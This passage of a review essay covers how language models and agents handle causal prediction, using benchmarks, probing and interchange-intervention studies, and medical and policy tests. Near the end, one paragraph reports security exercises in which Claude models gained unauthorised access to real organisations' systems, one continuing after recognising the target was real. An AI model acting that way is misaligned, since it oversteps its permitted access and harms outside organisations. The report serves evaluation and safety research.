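GPT-5.2 and Gemini therefore had more trouble with the structure that people also found harder. Only Claude showed the opposite pattern, which could be due to chance, given about 30 runs per structure.

### Predicting the consequences of an action

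OpenLock counts attempts, so it measures only indirectly whether an agent can predict an action's effect. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested predictions directly, using Scratch projects, which are small games and animations built by joining blocks of code. Running a project gives the true result of any action, so nobody has to label the answers by hand. The seven models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

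In one example, the player catches apples in a basket. The right arrow normally moves the basket by 40, but from position 208 it stops at 240, the edge of the screen. There it touches an apple, so the apple disappears, the score rises from 7 to 8, and a penguin changes costume. Only 6 of the 496 recorded values change, so a program that predicts no change gets the other 490 right and scores 98.8%.

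The models got between 88% and 95% of the values right when predicting the state of a project after 20 actions, but they rarely predicted events that did occur. On a separate set of 120 cases, they had to predict whether an event would occur, as it did in half of the cases, and name the chain of rules behind it. Across 840 answers, the models predicted an event only 12 times, and 10 of those predictions were correct. They missed the other 410 events and never gave a fully correct chain. Their accuracy was between 50.0% and 52.5%, while always answering "no event" would have scored 50%.

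These two results come from different cases, so they don't show a model predicting a state correctly and missing the event in the same run. The main experiments also hid each project's code. If the causal test hid it too, that would help explain why no model could name the exact rules. The models may also have treated "no event" as the safe answer, since they were usually right when they did predict an event. Telling them that half the cases contained an event might have changed the result considerably.

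Hidden code explains only part of the models' errors. Lin and Zhang gave the models 17 single-action cases from simple artificial projects, with and without the code. They gave credit only for values that changed and penalised changes the models invented. Seeing the code raised every model's score by 22 to 52 points, but the best score was still only 55.4%. It also moved GPT-5.6 Sol from third to first, so a model that infers rules well from behaviour is not necessarily good at following rules it can read. On 72 cases from real projects with the code hidden, no model predicted any changed value correctly.

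In another test, models had to predict the outcome after something in a project was altered, such as a starting position or a threshold. Kimi K3 had the best score on the 33 cases where some value changed (40.4%) but recognised only 37.0% of the 127 cases where nothing changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised all 127 but scored 19.7% on the other 33. An agent like Kimi K3 would often expect effects that don't occur, while one like DeepSeek V4 Flash would often miss effects that do. Their average scores across all the cases would not show which mistake to expect.

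### Why a perfect predictor can still be wrong when it acts

Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that training an agent on recorded actions and results can fail to prevent errors like those in ScratchWorld, however many records there are. They study agents that coordinate several components, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems.

Let s be the recorded state, a the agent's action and Y the result. The best possible predictor trained on observations, f(s, a), gives the average result among past cases with that state and action. When the agent itself chooses the action, its expected squared error is at least

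E[(E[Y | s, do(a)] − f(s, a))²].

This follows from splitting the error into two parts: the difference between the actual result and its true average under the intervention, and the difference between that true average and the prediction. After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes because the first part averages to zero. This leaves ordinary noise plus the squared gap between the true average and the predicted one.

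In the hospital example, a predictor without data on severity forecasts a recovery rate of 0.58 with treatment instead of 0.70. Its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 from noise plus 0.12² = 0.0144 from the gap between the two rates. Adding records of another million patients would not change the 0.0144. Errors this small are enough to make the treatment look harmful.

Kori and Russo's conditions imply that the gap disappears if no hidden factor influences both the action and the result. A shop's records would not meet this condition if human clerks had offered refunds partly because a customer sounded angry on the phone, and the records didn't include the customer's tone. If an earlier agent had chosen its actions using only the recorded state, the condition would hold. So the theorem doesn't imply that every agent trained on past data is unreliable.

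In a system with several components, the gap also spreads from one component to another. If payment affects delivery and doubles any error passed on, an error of 0.12 about payment becomes an error of 0.24 about delivery, and the squared error quadruples. Errors can also shrink, or cancel if they pass through two routes with opposite effects. In Song and Cai's simulations, strengthening the hidden factor from zero to one raised the observational predictor's squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a predictor with the true causal graph stayed at about 0.04. In a separate test, the advantage roughly halved, from 0.254 to 0.132, as the observed action revealed more about the hidden factor.

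### Finding the links between components

Song and Cai's method, CausalCompose, tries to learn which components affect which others. Each component records what the agent did to it and what changed, and the method looks for responses that reliably follow in other components. To act, the agent proposes an action, checks that its prerequisites hold, predicts the consequences, and then compares the prediction with the actual result.

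They also give a bound on how much evidence this takes. Suppose there are E true links, and each check has at least a probability q of including the necessary action and r of detecting the response. After N checks per link, the probability of missing any link is at most

E × exp(−Nqr).

Checking each link 27 times is enough to find all 10 links with 95% probability when q = 0.5 and r = 0.4. If the agent never performs the action needed to reveal a link, q is zero and the agent can't find that link, however much data it collects.

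The bound doesn't cover false links. The version analysed in the theorem keeps a link after a single positive check, and a method that connected everything to everything would never miss a link. For an agent moving between domains, false links are as serious as missing ones because they lead it to expect effects that don't occur.

### Where causal structure helped

Song and Cai then tested language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based game (ALFWorld) and on customer service for a shop and an airline (both from the τ-bench benchmark). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

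| What the agent used | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Predictions from past sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Causal model without interventions | not reported | 23.8 | 13.7 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

CausalCompose came first on household tasks and in both customer service domains. But in the customer service domains, a causal model without interventions did worse than no world model. Even the true graph helped with only one more household task out of 134, and in the airline domain it did worse than predictions from past sequences. CausalCompose's advantage over those predictions on household tasks also looks larger than it should, because the predictions did worse there than no world model.

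Small samples make some of these differences doubtful. Several of the shop scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some methods were tested on as few as 21 tasks. If so, the drop from 38.1% to 23.8% amounts to only three tasks. Song and Cai advise against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings.

How the agent received the causal information seems to have mattered as much as whether it was correct. In a separate customer service test, highlighting the current goal without changing the graph raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph, and from 45% to 60% for agents with a graph learned from data. An agent can therefore have the right causal model and still fail to use it, which may also explain GPT-5.2's results in OpenLock.

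It is also unclear whether the customer service gains have much to do with the theorem. Song and Cai didn't show that a hidden factor was misleading the other agents in these tasks. Customer service involves many explicit prerequisites, so CausalCompose might have helped mainly by reminding the agent to check them and to look at what each action had done. A checklist could do much of that without a causal model. One could test this by comparing CausalCompose with such a checklist, then changing how the shop's systems affect each other and seeing which agent adapts. The published experiments never changed these causal links after an agent had learned them, so they don't show whether its causal knowledge would carry over to a different shop.

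## Measurements inside the model

Some of Song and Cai's agents had the true causal graph of a shop but completed fewer than half of their tasks until the experimenters highlighted the current goal. A language model that gets the hospital question right and the magazine question wrong could likewise have the right causal structure and fail to use it. It may have reduced the magazine story to risk, advertisement and renewal, but then answered from an association between certain words and "harms". Or it may never have reduced the story to those variables and still need to learn how, which would produce the same wrong answer.

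Robertson and Wolff (2025) found this ambiguity in *LLM world models are mental*, which tested four models from 2023 and 2024. The models read the drawing code for pulley systems and estimated how much each system multiplied a pulling force. They gave the exact answer, a whole number from 1 to 5, in 23% to 26% of trials, while guessing would be right in about 20%. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, so they may mostly have been counting pulleys. They could usually tell a working system from a jumble of the same parts, but not from a connected system that transferred no force to the weight. Either a crude internal model of pulleys or a few rules of thumb about drawing code could produce these results.

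### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to compute some quantity from a network's internal activity. (The inductive bias probe, despite its name, fine-tunes the network instead.) Suppose a model reads the magazine question, and a probe can determine from its activity whether the advertisement raises or lowers renewals among similar subscribers. The activity then contains that information, but the model may not use it reliably, as with the driver's location in the network trained on the shortest taxi routes.

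*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) used probes to test whether models represent which causal question a piece of evidence is about. In one example, randomly chosen households receive letters reminding them to install a smart meter, and researchers use the letters to estimate how meters affect electricity use. This works only if the letters affect electricity use solely through the meters. But the letters also reduce it in homes that can't have a meter, because they include tips on saving energy. That result challenges the study if the question is whether the tips matter, but it is about the wrong target if the question is whether pressure from landlords to renovate matters.

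The test has 49 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair contain the same evidence, word for word, but different questions. A probe recovers a pair only if it labels both prompts correctly, so it can't succeed just by detecting whether the evidence sounds good or bad. Two people labelled the prompts independently, and both matched the answer key on both prompts in 45 of the 49 pairs. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

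| What supplied the labels | Pairs recovered, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's internal activity | 21 |
| The same, trained without examples of the type of evidence tested | 21 |
| Linear classifier on the model's scores for the four answer options | 8 |
| The model's highest-scoring option | 4 |
| Best classifier that used only the text | 4 |

In at least 17 pairs, the probe on Qwen2.5 classified both prompts correctly while the model's preferred option was wrong for at least one. Probes on two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, recovered 21 and 18 pairs. A probe that always correctly identified whether the evidence was favourable, but guessed at random whether it addressed the question, would recover about 12 pairs.

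Part of the difference between 21 and 4 may come from unfamiliar labels. The probe learned them from 144 labelled examples, while the models had only a one-line definition of each. The classifier trained on the option scores had the same examples but only four numbers per prompt. Kong and Li also didn't let the models write out an answer, so we don't know how many pairs they would have recovered by reasoning at length. Kong and Li claim only that a linear probe can decode the labels, not that the models use this information when they answer.

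### Swapping activity between two questions

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the network. An interchange intervention does this by copying activity from one run of the network into another. Researchers start with a simple causal model of the task. For the hospital and magazine questions, that model could have a variable for the direction of the effect among similar people ("raises" or "lowers"). This variable and the wording of the question together determine the answer.

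Suppose the base question describes a magazine whose advertisement lowers renewals by 10 points among both at-risk and loyal subscribers. It asks whether mailing the advertisement to everyone would lower renewals. The source question asks whether treating everyone in the hospital would raise recovery. The model correctly answers "yes" to both.

The researcher runs the source question and records the activity in the part of the network that seems to hold the direction. The researcher then runs the base question, replaces that part's activity with the recording, and lets the rest of the network finish. If the network uses the direction as in the simple model, it now combines "raises" with a question about lowering, so it should answer "no". Both original answers were "yes", so copying the source answer can't explain a change to "no".

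The predictions differ depending on whether one mechanism serves both domains or each has its own.

| Where the copied activity comes from | Answer if the mechanism is shared | Answer if each domain has its own |
|---|---|---|
| A magazine question where the advertisement raises renewals | No | No |
| A hospital question where the treatment raises recovery | No | Yes |
| A hospital question where the treatment lowers recovery | Yes | Yes |

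The first row checks that the researcher has found the right part of the network for magazines, and a similar swap between two hospital questions would do the same for hospitals. The third checks that activity from a hospital question doesn't disrupt the magazine run merely because it comes from a different domain. Only the second row distinguishes between the two hypotheses. A "no" in that row is good evidence of sharing, but a "yes" is weaker evidence against it, because the network might store the same variable in a different layer for each domain.

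The same swap can help locate the cause of a contradiction. If the model gets a magazine question wrong, and copying the direction from a hospital question with the same structure corrects the answer, then the later steps must be able to handle magazines. The error probably arose earlier, when the model failed to work out the direction from the magazine story.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a child who judges whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two judgments agree. If the child can do this with faces but not with arrows, the child's internal signal for "same" represents sameness only within a limited domain. A network could likewise have a variable for "raises" that only medical text activates.

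### Finding the variable

The direction of the effect probably doesn't sit in a single neuron. A layer's activity is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a variable may correspond to a mixture of them. The usual method therefore searches for a set of directions, written as the rows of a matrix Q, and swaps only the part of the activity that lies along them:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

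For example, if the activity consists of two numbers and Q picks out the second, swapping that number from a source activity of (5, 3) into a base activity of (2, −1) gives (2, 3). The search adjusts Q so that as many swaps as possible produce the outputs that the simple model predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted outputs.

To test for a shared mechanism, a researcher could find Q using only hospital questions and then apply it unchanged to magazine questions. If the search includes both domains, it may find separate directions for each and combine them, which would make two mechanisms look like one.

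Nobody seems to have taken measurements inside a model as it answers causal questions from two subject areas. The nearest evidence is from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, which studied five tasks with known internal mechanisms. In one, a language model is asked whether a price lies between two others. Changing the currency from familiar dollars to unfamiliar lira doesn't affect the comparison, but it lowers the model's accuracy.

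The experimenters wanted to predict which of the model's answers to unfamiliar questions were right, without checking them. For a lira question, they extracted the model's internal value for the key variable and inserted it into runs on dollar questions that the model had answered correctly. If those runs then gave the model's answer to the lira question, the experimenters took this as a sign that the model had used its usual mechanism and was probably right.

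The score for such predictions was the AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the tasks, this method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on probes that ignored causal roles. So in these tasks, changing the content sometimes stopped the usual mechanism from working, and inspecting the mechanism helped predict when.

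That is encouraging for detecting inconsistency before it causes harm, but dollars and lira are much closer to each other than hospitals and magazines are. The method also requires researchers to have already found a mechanism and checked the answers to a set of questions.

### Why models make human mistakes

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compares language models with people on everyday causal questions. In one question, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 0.50. The 142 people averaged 0.71. Of the 46 models, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. The model whose answers most resembled people's, gemma-4-12b, scored 0.61.

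| Type of question | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 0.92 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 0.79 |
| An action moves an object | 0.88 |
| An action leaves an object in place | 0.70 |
| In front or behind, distant landmark | 0.75 |
| In front or behind, nearby object | 0.67 |
| Compass direction, distant landmark | 0.64 |
| Compass direction, nearby object | 0.58 |

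People were more accurate when asked about Ali's position relative to a distant city such as Chicago than relative to a nearby painting, although the reasoning is the same. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people rarely use compass directions. That would explain the last two rows, though the margins of error overlap slightly. It doesn't explain why "in front" and "behind" were also harder with nearby objects. In their discussion section, Studdiford and Lupyan state the opposite about those questions, contradicting their results.

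A follow-up experiment changed only the object, and the effects were much larger. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1% said so when the coffee was replaced with stew. Inattention can't explain a score so far below 50%. In a separate group, people who got a question wrong also tended to get it wrong again later.

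People can therefore contradict themselves when the content of a problem changes, much as language models do. But the stew question may measure how people read a story as well as how they reason about causes. Someone who hears about a stew and a stove may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. The hospital and magazine questions are less open to such assumptions because they state all the relevant numbers.

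### Switching off parts of the model

Studdiford and Lupyan then studied attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, in gemma-4-12b and other open models. They often call these heads neurons. For each question, they wrote three variants that change the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that leave it the same, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain.

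The researchers replaced one head's activity on the original question with its activity on a variant, then measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. To cover many models, they estimated this change using only the head's direct influence on the output. They classified heads that responded more to changes like "south" as abstraction-sensitive, and heads that responded more to changes like the mountain as content-sensitive. The models had both kinds, and the activity of content-sensitive heads better predicted which questions people would get right.

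Next, they switched off groups of heads by setting their outputs to zero. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly made gemma-4-12b's answers less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads affected this similarity less than switching off random heads did. The same pattern appeared across the 15 models they analysed this way. They conclude that these models resemble people because both rely heavily on pattern matching, but don't claim the models have no abstract causal knowledge.

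This explains why the models answer like people, not why they answer correctly. Nearly everyone says the stew gets warmer, but the answer key has "colder" as correct. Switching off the heads behind the "warmer" answer could therefore make a model more accurate but less like people.

Switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' average preference for right answers more than switching off the other heads did, but the evidence for this was much weaker, with t statistics of 2 to 3 compared with 12 to 15 for likeness to people. Content-sensitive heads therefore probably contribute to right answers as well as humanlike mistakes. Gemma-4-12b also had an accuracy of only 0.61, so there was little correct reasoning to disrupt.

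The position of the heads could account for some of the results. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, and a disturbance there affects every later layer. The random heads came from all over the network, so they don't control for this. Comparing each group with random heads from the same layers would control for position.

The experiment also doesn't explain how the best models reached 0.87 and 0.90, because Studdiford and Lupyan accessed those models only through their developers' services and couldn't inspect them. They suggest that better performance may come from forming abstractions suited to the task. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so a group with enough computing power could test this. An especially useful test would be whether its abstraction-sensitive heads matter more on questions like the one about the stew, where the model has to ignore the content to answer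 correctly.

### When the mapping does the reasoning

All claims about internal variables depend on a mapping between a network's activity and a simple causal model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on how complicated this mapping can be, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each possible output can be produced by some pattern of activity in each layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

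In the hospital example, if a layer's activity preserves the whole question, a complicated mapping can reconstruct the question and compute the direction of the effect itself, making it look as though the network has a variable for direction. During a swap, the mapping can calculate what the answer should become and set the layer's activity to produce it. The swap succeeds even if the network only compares raw recovery rates, because the mapping is doing the causal reasoning.

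Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the language model must continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a complicated mapping, swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time even in untrained models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in trained models.

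Given these results, researchers who allow any mapping learn nothing from a perfect score, but restricting themselves to linear mappings may make them miss variables that a network stores in another form. Small recurrent networks, for example, sometimes store sequences of symbols non-linearly. The same problem came up earlier with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complicated probes but never agreed on one.

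### Replies to the objection

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but disputes its importance. Even a contrived mapping gives a researcher control over the network, so in a minimal sense the network implements the algorithm. But a good explanation should also predict how the network will respond to new inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help with that. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem doesn't guarantee the mapping will work on inputs it wasn't fitted to.

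The reply also argues that contrived mappings are very hard to find. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, that was true of only one algorithm, which stored a copy of the first input. Swaps based on that algorithm succeeded about half the time, no better than chance, even with a complicated mapping. Contrived mappings for the other algorithms were easy enough to find that the practical problem remains.

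A more convincing part of the reply is that linear mappings, besides being convenient, are more likely to match how the network works, because later layers can easily use information in linear form. The lira experiment supports this, because its linear mappings predicted the model's behaviour on inputs they hadn't been fitted to.

The reply applies the same point to Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptable agents. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated it can be to reconstruct an agent's causal model, and it doesn't imply that the agent stores the model in a form anyone could find by looking inside it.

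These arguments suggest two precautions in the hospital and magazine example. The first is to fit the mapping in one domain and test it in the other, since a mapping that has only memorised answers to hospital questions should fail on magazine questions. The second is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. A mapping powerful enough to do the reasoning for both stories itself could pass the first test, but it should do nearly as well on the random network, which would show that its success depends little on what the trained network has learned.

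### Testing the tests

Even with a sensible mapping, interchange interventions can miss a faulty explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over thirty measures on ten systems whose correct explanations are known, including a gas, a predator–prey simulation and an old computer processor. They checked whether each measure could distinguish the correct explanation of each system from versions they had deliberately broken. Only measures based on causal abstraction did so reliably.

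They also built six small cases in which an explanation is subtly wrong. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six. It checks only the final output, so it can miss errors in the intermediate steps, and it doesn't disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

The second weakness matters for consistency across domains. Suppose a model has a shared variable for the direction of an effect, but the word "advertisement" causes another part of the network to push the answer towards "harms". Swapping the shared variable could still have the predicted effect in nearly every test, and the researcher would conclude that one mechanism handles both domains. The researcher would have to disturb the rest of the network as well to find the second influence.

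Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the causal abstraction error. To compute it, they intervene at random on the detailed system, including the parts that are supposed to be irrelevant, and average its disagreement with the simple model. The measure detected all six faults, but it missed two when they left out the interventions on the supposedly irrelevant parts.

The same researchers designed the measure and the six cases, so an independent set of cases would be a fairer test. The only neural network among the ten systems is a transformer that they compiled from a program, which is probably much tidier than a trained one. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't rule out contrived mappings.

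About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rare errors take more tests to find. If an explanation fails on 1% of inputs, about 300 random tests are needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If those failures all come from one subject that seldom appears in the tests, testing each subject separately would find them much sooner.

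## Relying on learned world models in medicine, policy and autonomous action

A hospital or ministry that uses a commercial language model usually can't swap the model's internal activations between two runs, so it has to judge the model by its answers and by other people's tests.

Relying on learned world models is arguably dangerous because organisations may use a model outside the domains where its developer tested it and found that it did well. Its explanations would sound just as competent there, so people would trust it just as much, and nothing would warn them when its causal knowledge didn't carry over.

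There is good evidence that most causal tests don't resemble the work language models are used for. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* (Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the health-records company Epic uses GPT-4 to draft notes and replies to patients at more than 150 health systems. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys benchmarks on causes in particular situations and finds that few use clinical or legal records, and few include questions about interventions.

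There is also evidence that a model's explanation can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that decide whether patients can join a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. The decision changed in only 59.5% of cases for GPT-5 and 65.0% for GPT-4.1. Some of the remaining rejections could be correct because the patient had another disqualifying condition, but in those cases the original explanation was incomplete.

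The claim about trust has less support. None of these studies measured whether people trust a model in a new domain because its explanations sound like the ones it gives in a familiar domain.

### Changing the options or the format

Several tests of medical reasoning change how a question looks but not which decision is right. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In tests from March and April 2025, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% on those 68 questions, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table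 are inconsistent about which model lost how much.

Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign of pattern matching, but the new questions are also harder. A model only has to rank the right option first on the original question, while on the new one it has to judge that every remaining option is unacceptable. Nearly a third of the sampled questions were left out of the test set, perhaps because another option became defensible once the best one was gone. Without scores from doctors on both versions, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the extra difficulty.

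*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. The test used 60 written cases in 16 versions each, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

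Those 64 responses came from only four cases, two about a worsening asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The two asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the system correctly identified rising carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". It made no such errors on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis.

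ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, and requiring that format can change the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, couldn't access ChatGPT Health, so they tested other models. On their own asthma test case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 0 and 25 runs, respectively. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

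On the four original emergencies, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave insufficiently urgent answers 17% of the time with the original prompt. With a patient-style message, the rate was 50% when they answered in prose and 21% when they answered with a letter. Every prose answer marked as an error recommended same-day care, which the scorers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". So a change in the error rate could reflect a change in the advice or in how the scorers classified it.

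These findings don't mean that triage errors are only artefacts. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, newer systems gave insufficiently urgent advice on high-risk respiratory questions: ChatGPT-5.5 in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### Separating causal errors from sensitivity to wording

A model's answer to a medical question is unreliable if it changes with the answer format, because the format doesn't affect what is wrong with the patient or what a treatment would do. However, the change doesn't show that the model misunderstands the disease.

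A tester can separate the two problems by changing the format and a causal fact independently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes a case in which the right starting dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, is 1,500 units for a 50 kg patient and 3,000 units for a 100 kg patient. A tester could ask about both weights, once with lettered options and once without. If a model gives the same dose for both weights in both formats, it is ignoring weight. If it doubles the dose when answering in prose but picks the wrong letter when given options, it has a problem with the format.

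Different prompts can also lead a model to answer different causal questions. In one case from Prosperi and colleagues, a patient with a history of muscle disease takes the HIV drug bictegravir, and the question is whether starting atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, would raise the risk of muscle damage. With a short prompt, models from 2024 or earlier answered yes in 47 of 50 runs. A longer prompt focused on drug interactions had produced the answer no, because the two drugs don't interact. But atorvastatin can damage muscle by itself, so yes is the better answer to the question as worded. The longer prompt seems to have replaced a question about atorvastatin's whole effect with one about the interaction.

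The framing of a case can change which decision is right. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, models recommended surgical clipping of brain aneurysms much less often when the patient told the story in the first person. This isn't necessarily an error, because a patient's fear of surgery is a reason to discuss other options.

### When the right treatment changes

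Tests that change which decision is right come closer to measuring causal knowledge. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) introduces 2,015 test cases in which a patient has a new complication, such as an allergy, a second illness or an interacting drug. In many cases, the complication rules out a standard treatment. Six models, including o1 and Qwen3.5, scored 93–96% on MedQA but only 62–69% on these cases.

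The 30-point gap probably overstates the problem. Cho and colleagues compared two different sets of questions, not the same cases with and without the complication. Their answer key comes from a database of drugs and diseases that has missing links and doesn't rank treatments as a guideline would. They also leave out how severe the disease is, which could change a doctor's choice of treatment.

Their training experiment is more informative. Qwen-3-8B, a small model, avoided the ruled-out drug only 41% of the time. Fine-tuning it on medical facts written as ordinary questions barely changed this rate (40%), but fine-tuning on matched facts written as treatment decisions raised it to 62%. Some of that gain may come from learning the format of the test, but the result still suggests that a model can learn which drugs are unsafe for which patients and fail to use this knowledge when choosing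 a drug.

Researchers can also create a conflict by combining a familiar pattern with a fact that makes it irrelevant. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about a patient who takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but who has no brain. On 100 questions of this kind, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and performance on a question about a missing brain is weak evidence of performance in ordinary care.

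Models can also do well when the relevant rule is well known. *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* found that, in a small set of invented cases, three systems identified the main reasons to avoid combined hormonal contraceptives and suggested suitable alternatives.

### Moving to another country

In *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to over-transfer. They wrote 30 cases in which American guidelines on brain and spine imaging conflicted with guidelines from elsewhere. When the prompt named no guideline, GPT-o3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 each followed the American advice in 27 cases. The models still did so in 24 to 26 cases when the prompt was in French.

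The researchers then told the models which guideline to follow. The table shows how often the models followed it correctly in tests run in spring 2025.

| Model | American guideline, named | Other guideline, named | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, full text attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
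| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |

The models probably knew the other guidelines less well, since attaching the text corrected most of the errors. They over-transferred a recommendation, which isn't quite the same as over-transferring a causal effect. A recommendation combines predicted effects with local costs, equipment and priorities, any of which can differ between countries. American stroke protocols use a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving clot-dissolving drugs, while French ones favour an early MRI scan. A scan can reveal the same things in Lille and Boston and still be the right choice in only one of them, because the hospitals organise stroke care differently.

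### What a policymaker needs to know about the target

A minister who asks a model about a job-training subsidy has the same problem as the radiologist in Lille, but has no guideline to attach. Suppose the subsidy raises employment among participants by 8 percentage points where vacancies are plentiful and by 1 point where they are scarce. As with the treatment in the two cities, the average effect then depends on the local population, here the share of participants who live where vacancies are plentiful.

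If the subsidy is worth its cost only when the gain exceeds 4 points, the minister needs to know whether more than about 43% (3/7) of local participants live near plentiful vacancies. The minister could find this out from a rough survey, but not from a better explanation of the original study.

Before using the prediction, the minister would therefore need to know which local conditions change the effect and how common they are. Other facts matter too:

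- what the local programme would actually provide, and whether the agencies in charge could deliver it
- what participants would do without it, since they may already have access to similar training
- whether the effect would survive expansion, because participants might take jobs that other people would otherwise have filled
- which study the model's prediction rests on, and whether that study measured the outcome the minister cares about

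Giving a model the original finding does not replace this information. In EconCausal, seeing a related study's result did not improve models' performance on average. The minister could still use a model to list conditions that might matter, then check them against local data.

### Agents that mistake a real system for a simulated one

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a possible case of over-transfer by agents. During security exercises, three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had wrongly told them that they had no internet access, and for most of each run they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They applied the assumption that nobody outside the exercise would be harmed, which is safe in a simulation but was false here. Because the prompts were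 misleading, the incidents are weak evidence about the models' own causal knowledge. A false belief also can't fully explain the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and continued.

### Checks a deployer can run

An organisation can take questions that a model answers well in a tested domain and rewrite them for the target domain, keeping the structure and numbers the same. It should ask each version several times to measure how much the answers vary by chance. This check will miss an error the model makes in both domains. It also misses rare contradictions: if 50 randomly chosen pairs produce none, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. Because matched questions state the causal rules, a model can pass even if it cannot recall the rules it would need in actual use.

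The organisation can add cases where the right answer should change, such as the heparin question, and cases with irrelevant changes. It needs both, since a model that changes its answer after any new information would pass the first kind. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) included irrelevant changes, such as whether a patient's case number was odd or even, in a test about choosing between two patients. It found that models didn't change their decisions merely because someone asked them to reconsider.

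Such test cases cover only the factors the tester thought of, and someone has to know the right answer to each. Leaving this to another model is risky. In *Beyond Accuracy*, an automated judge gave a change in a patient's sex full marks for plausibility. The change was realistic, but it didn't affect the right answer, so the case couldn't test whether a model would change its answer when it should.

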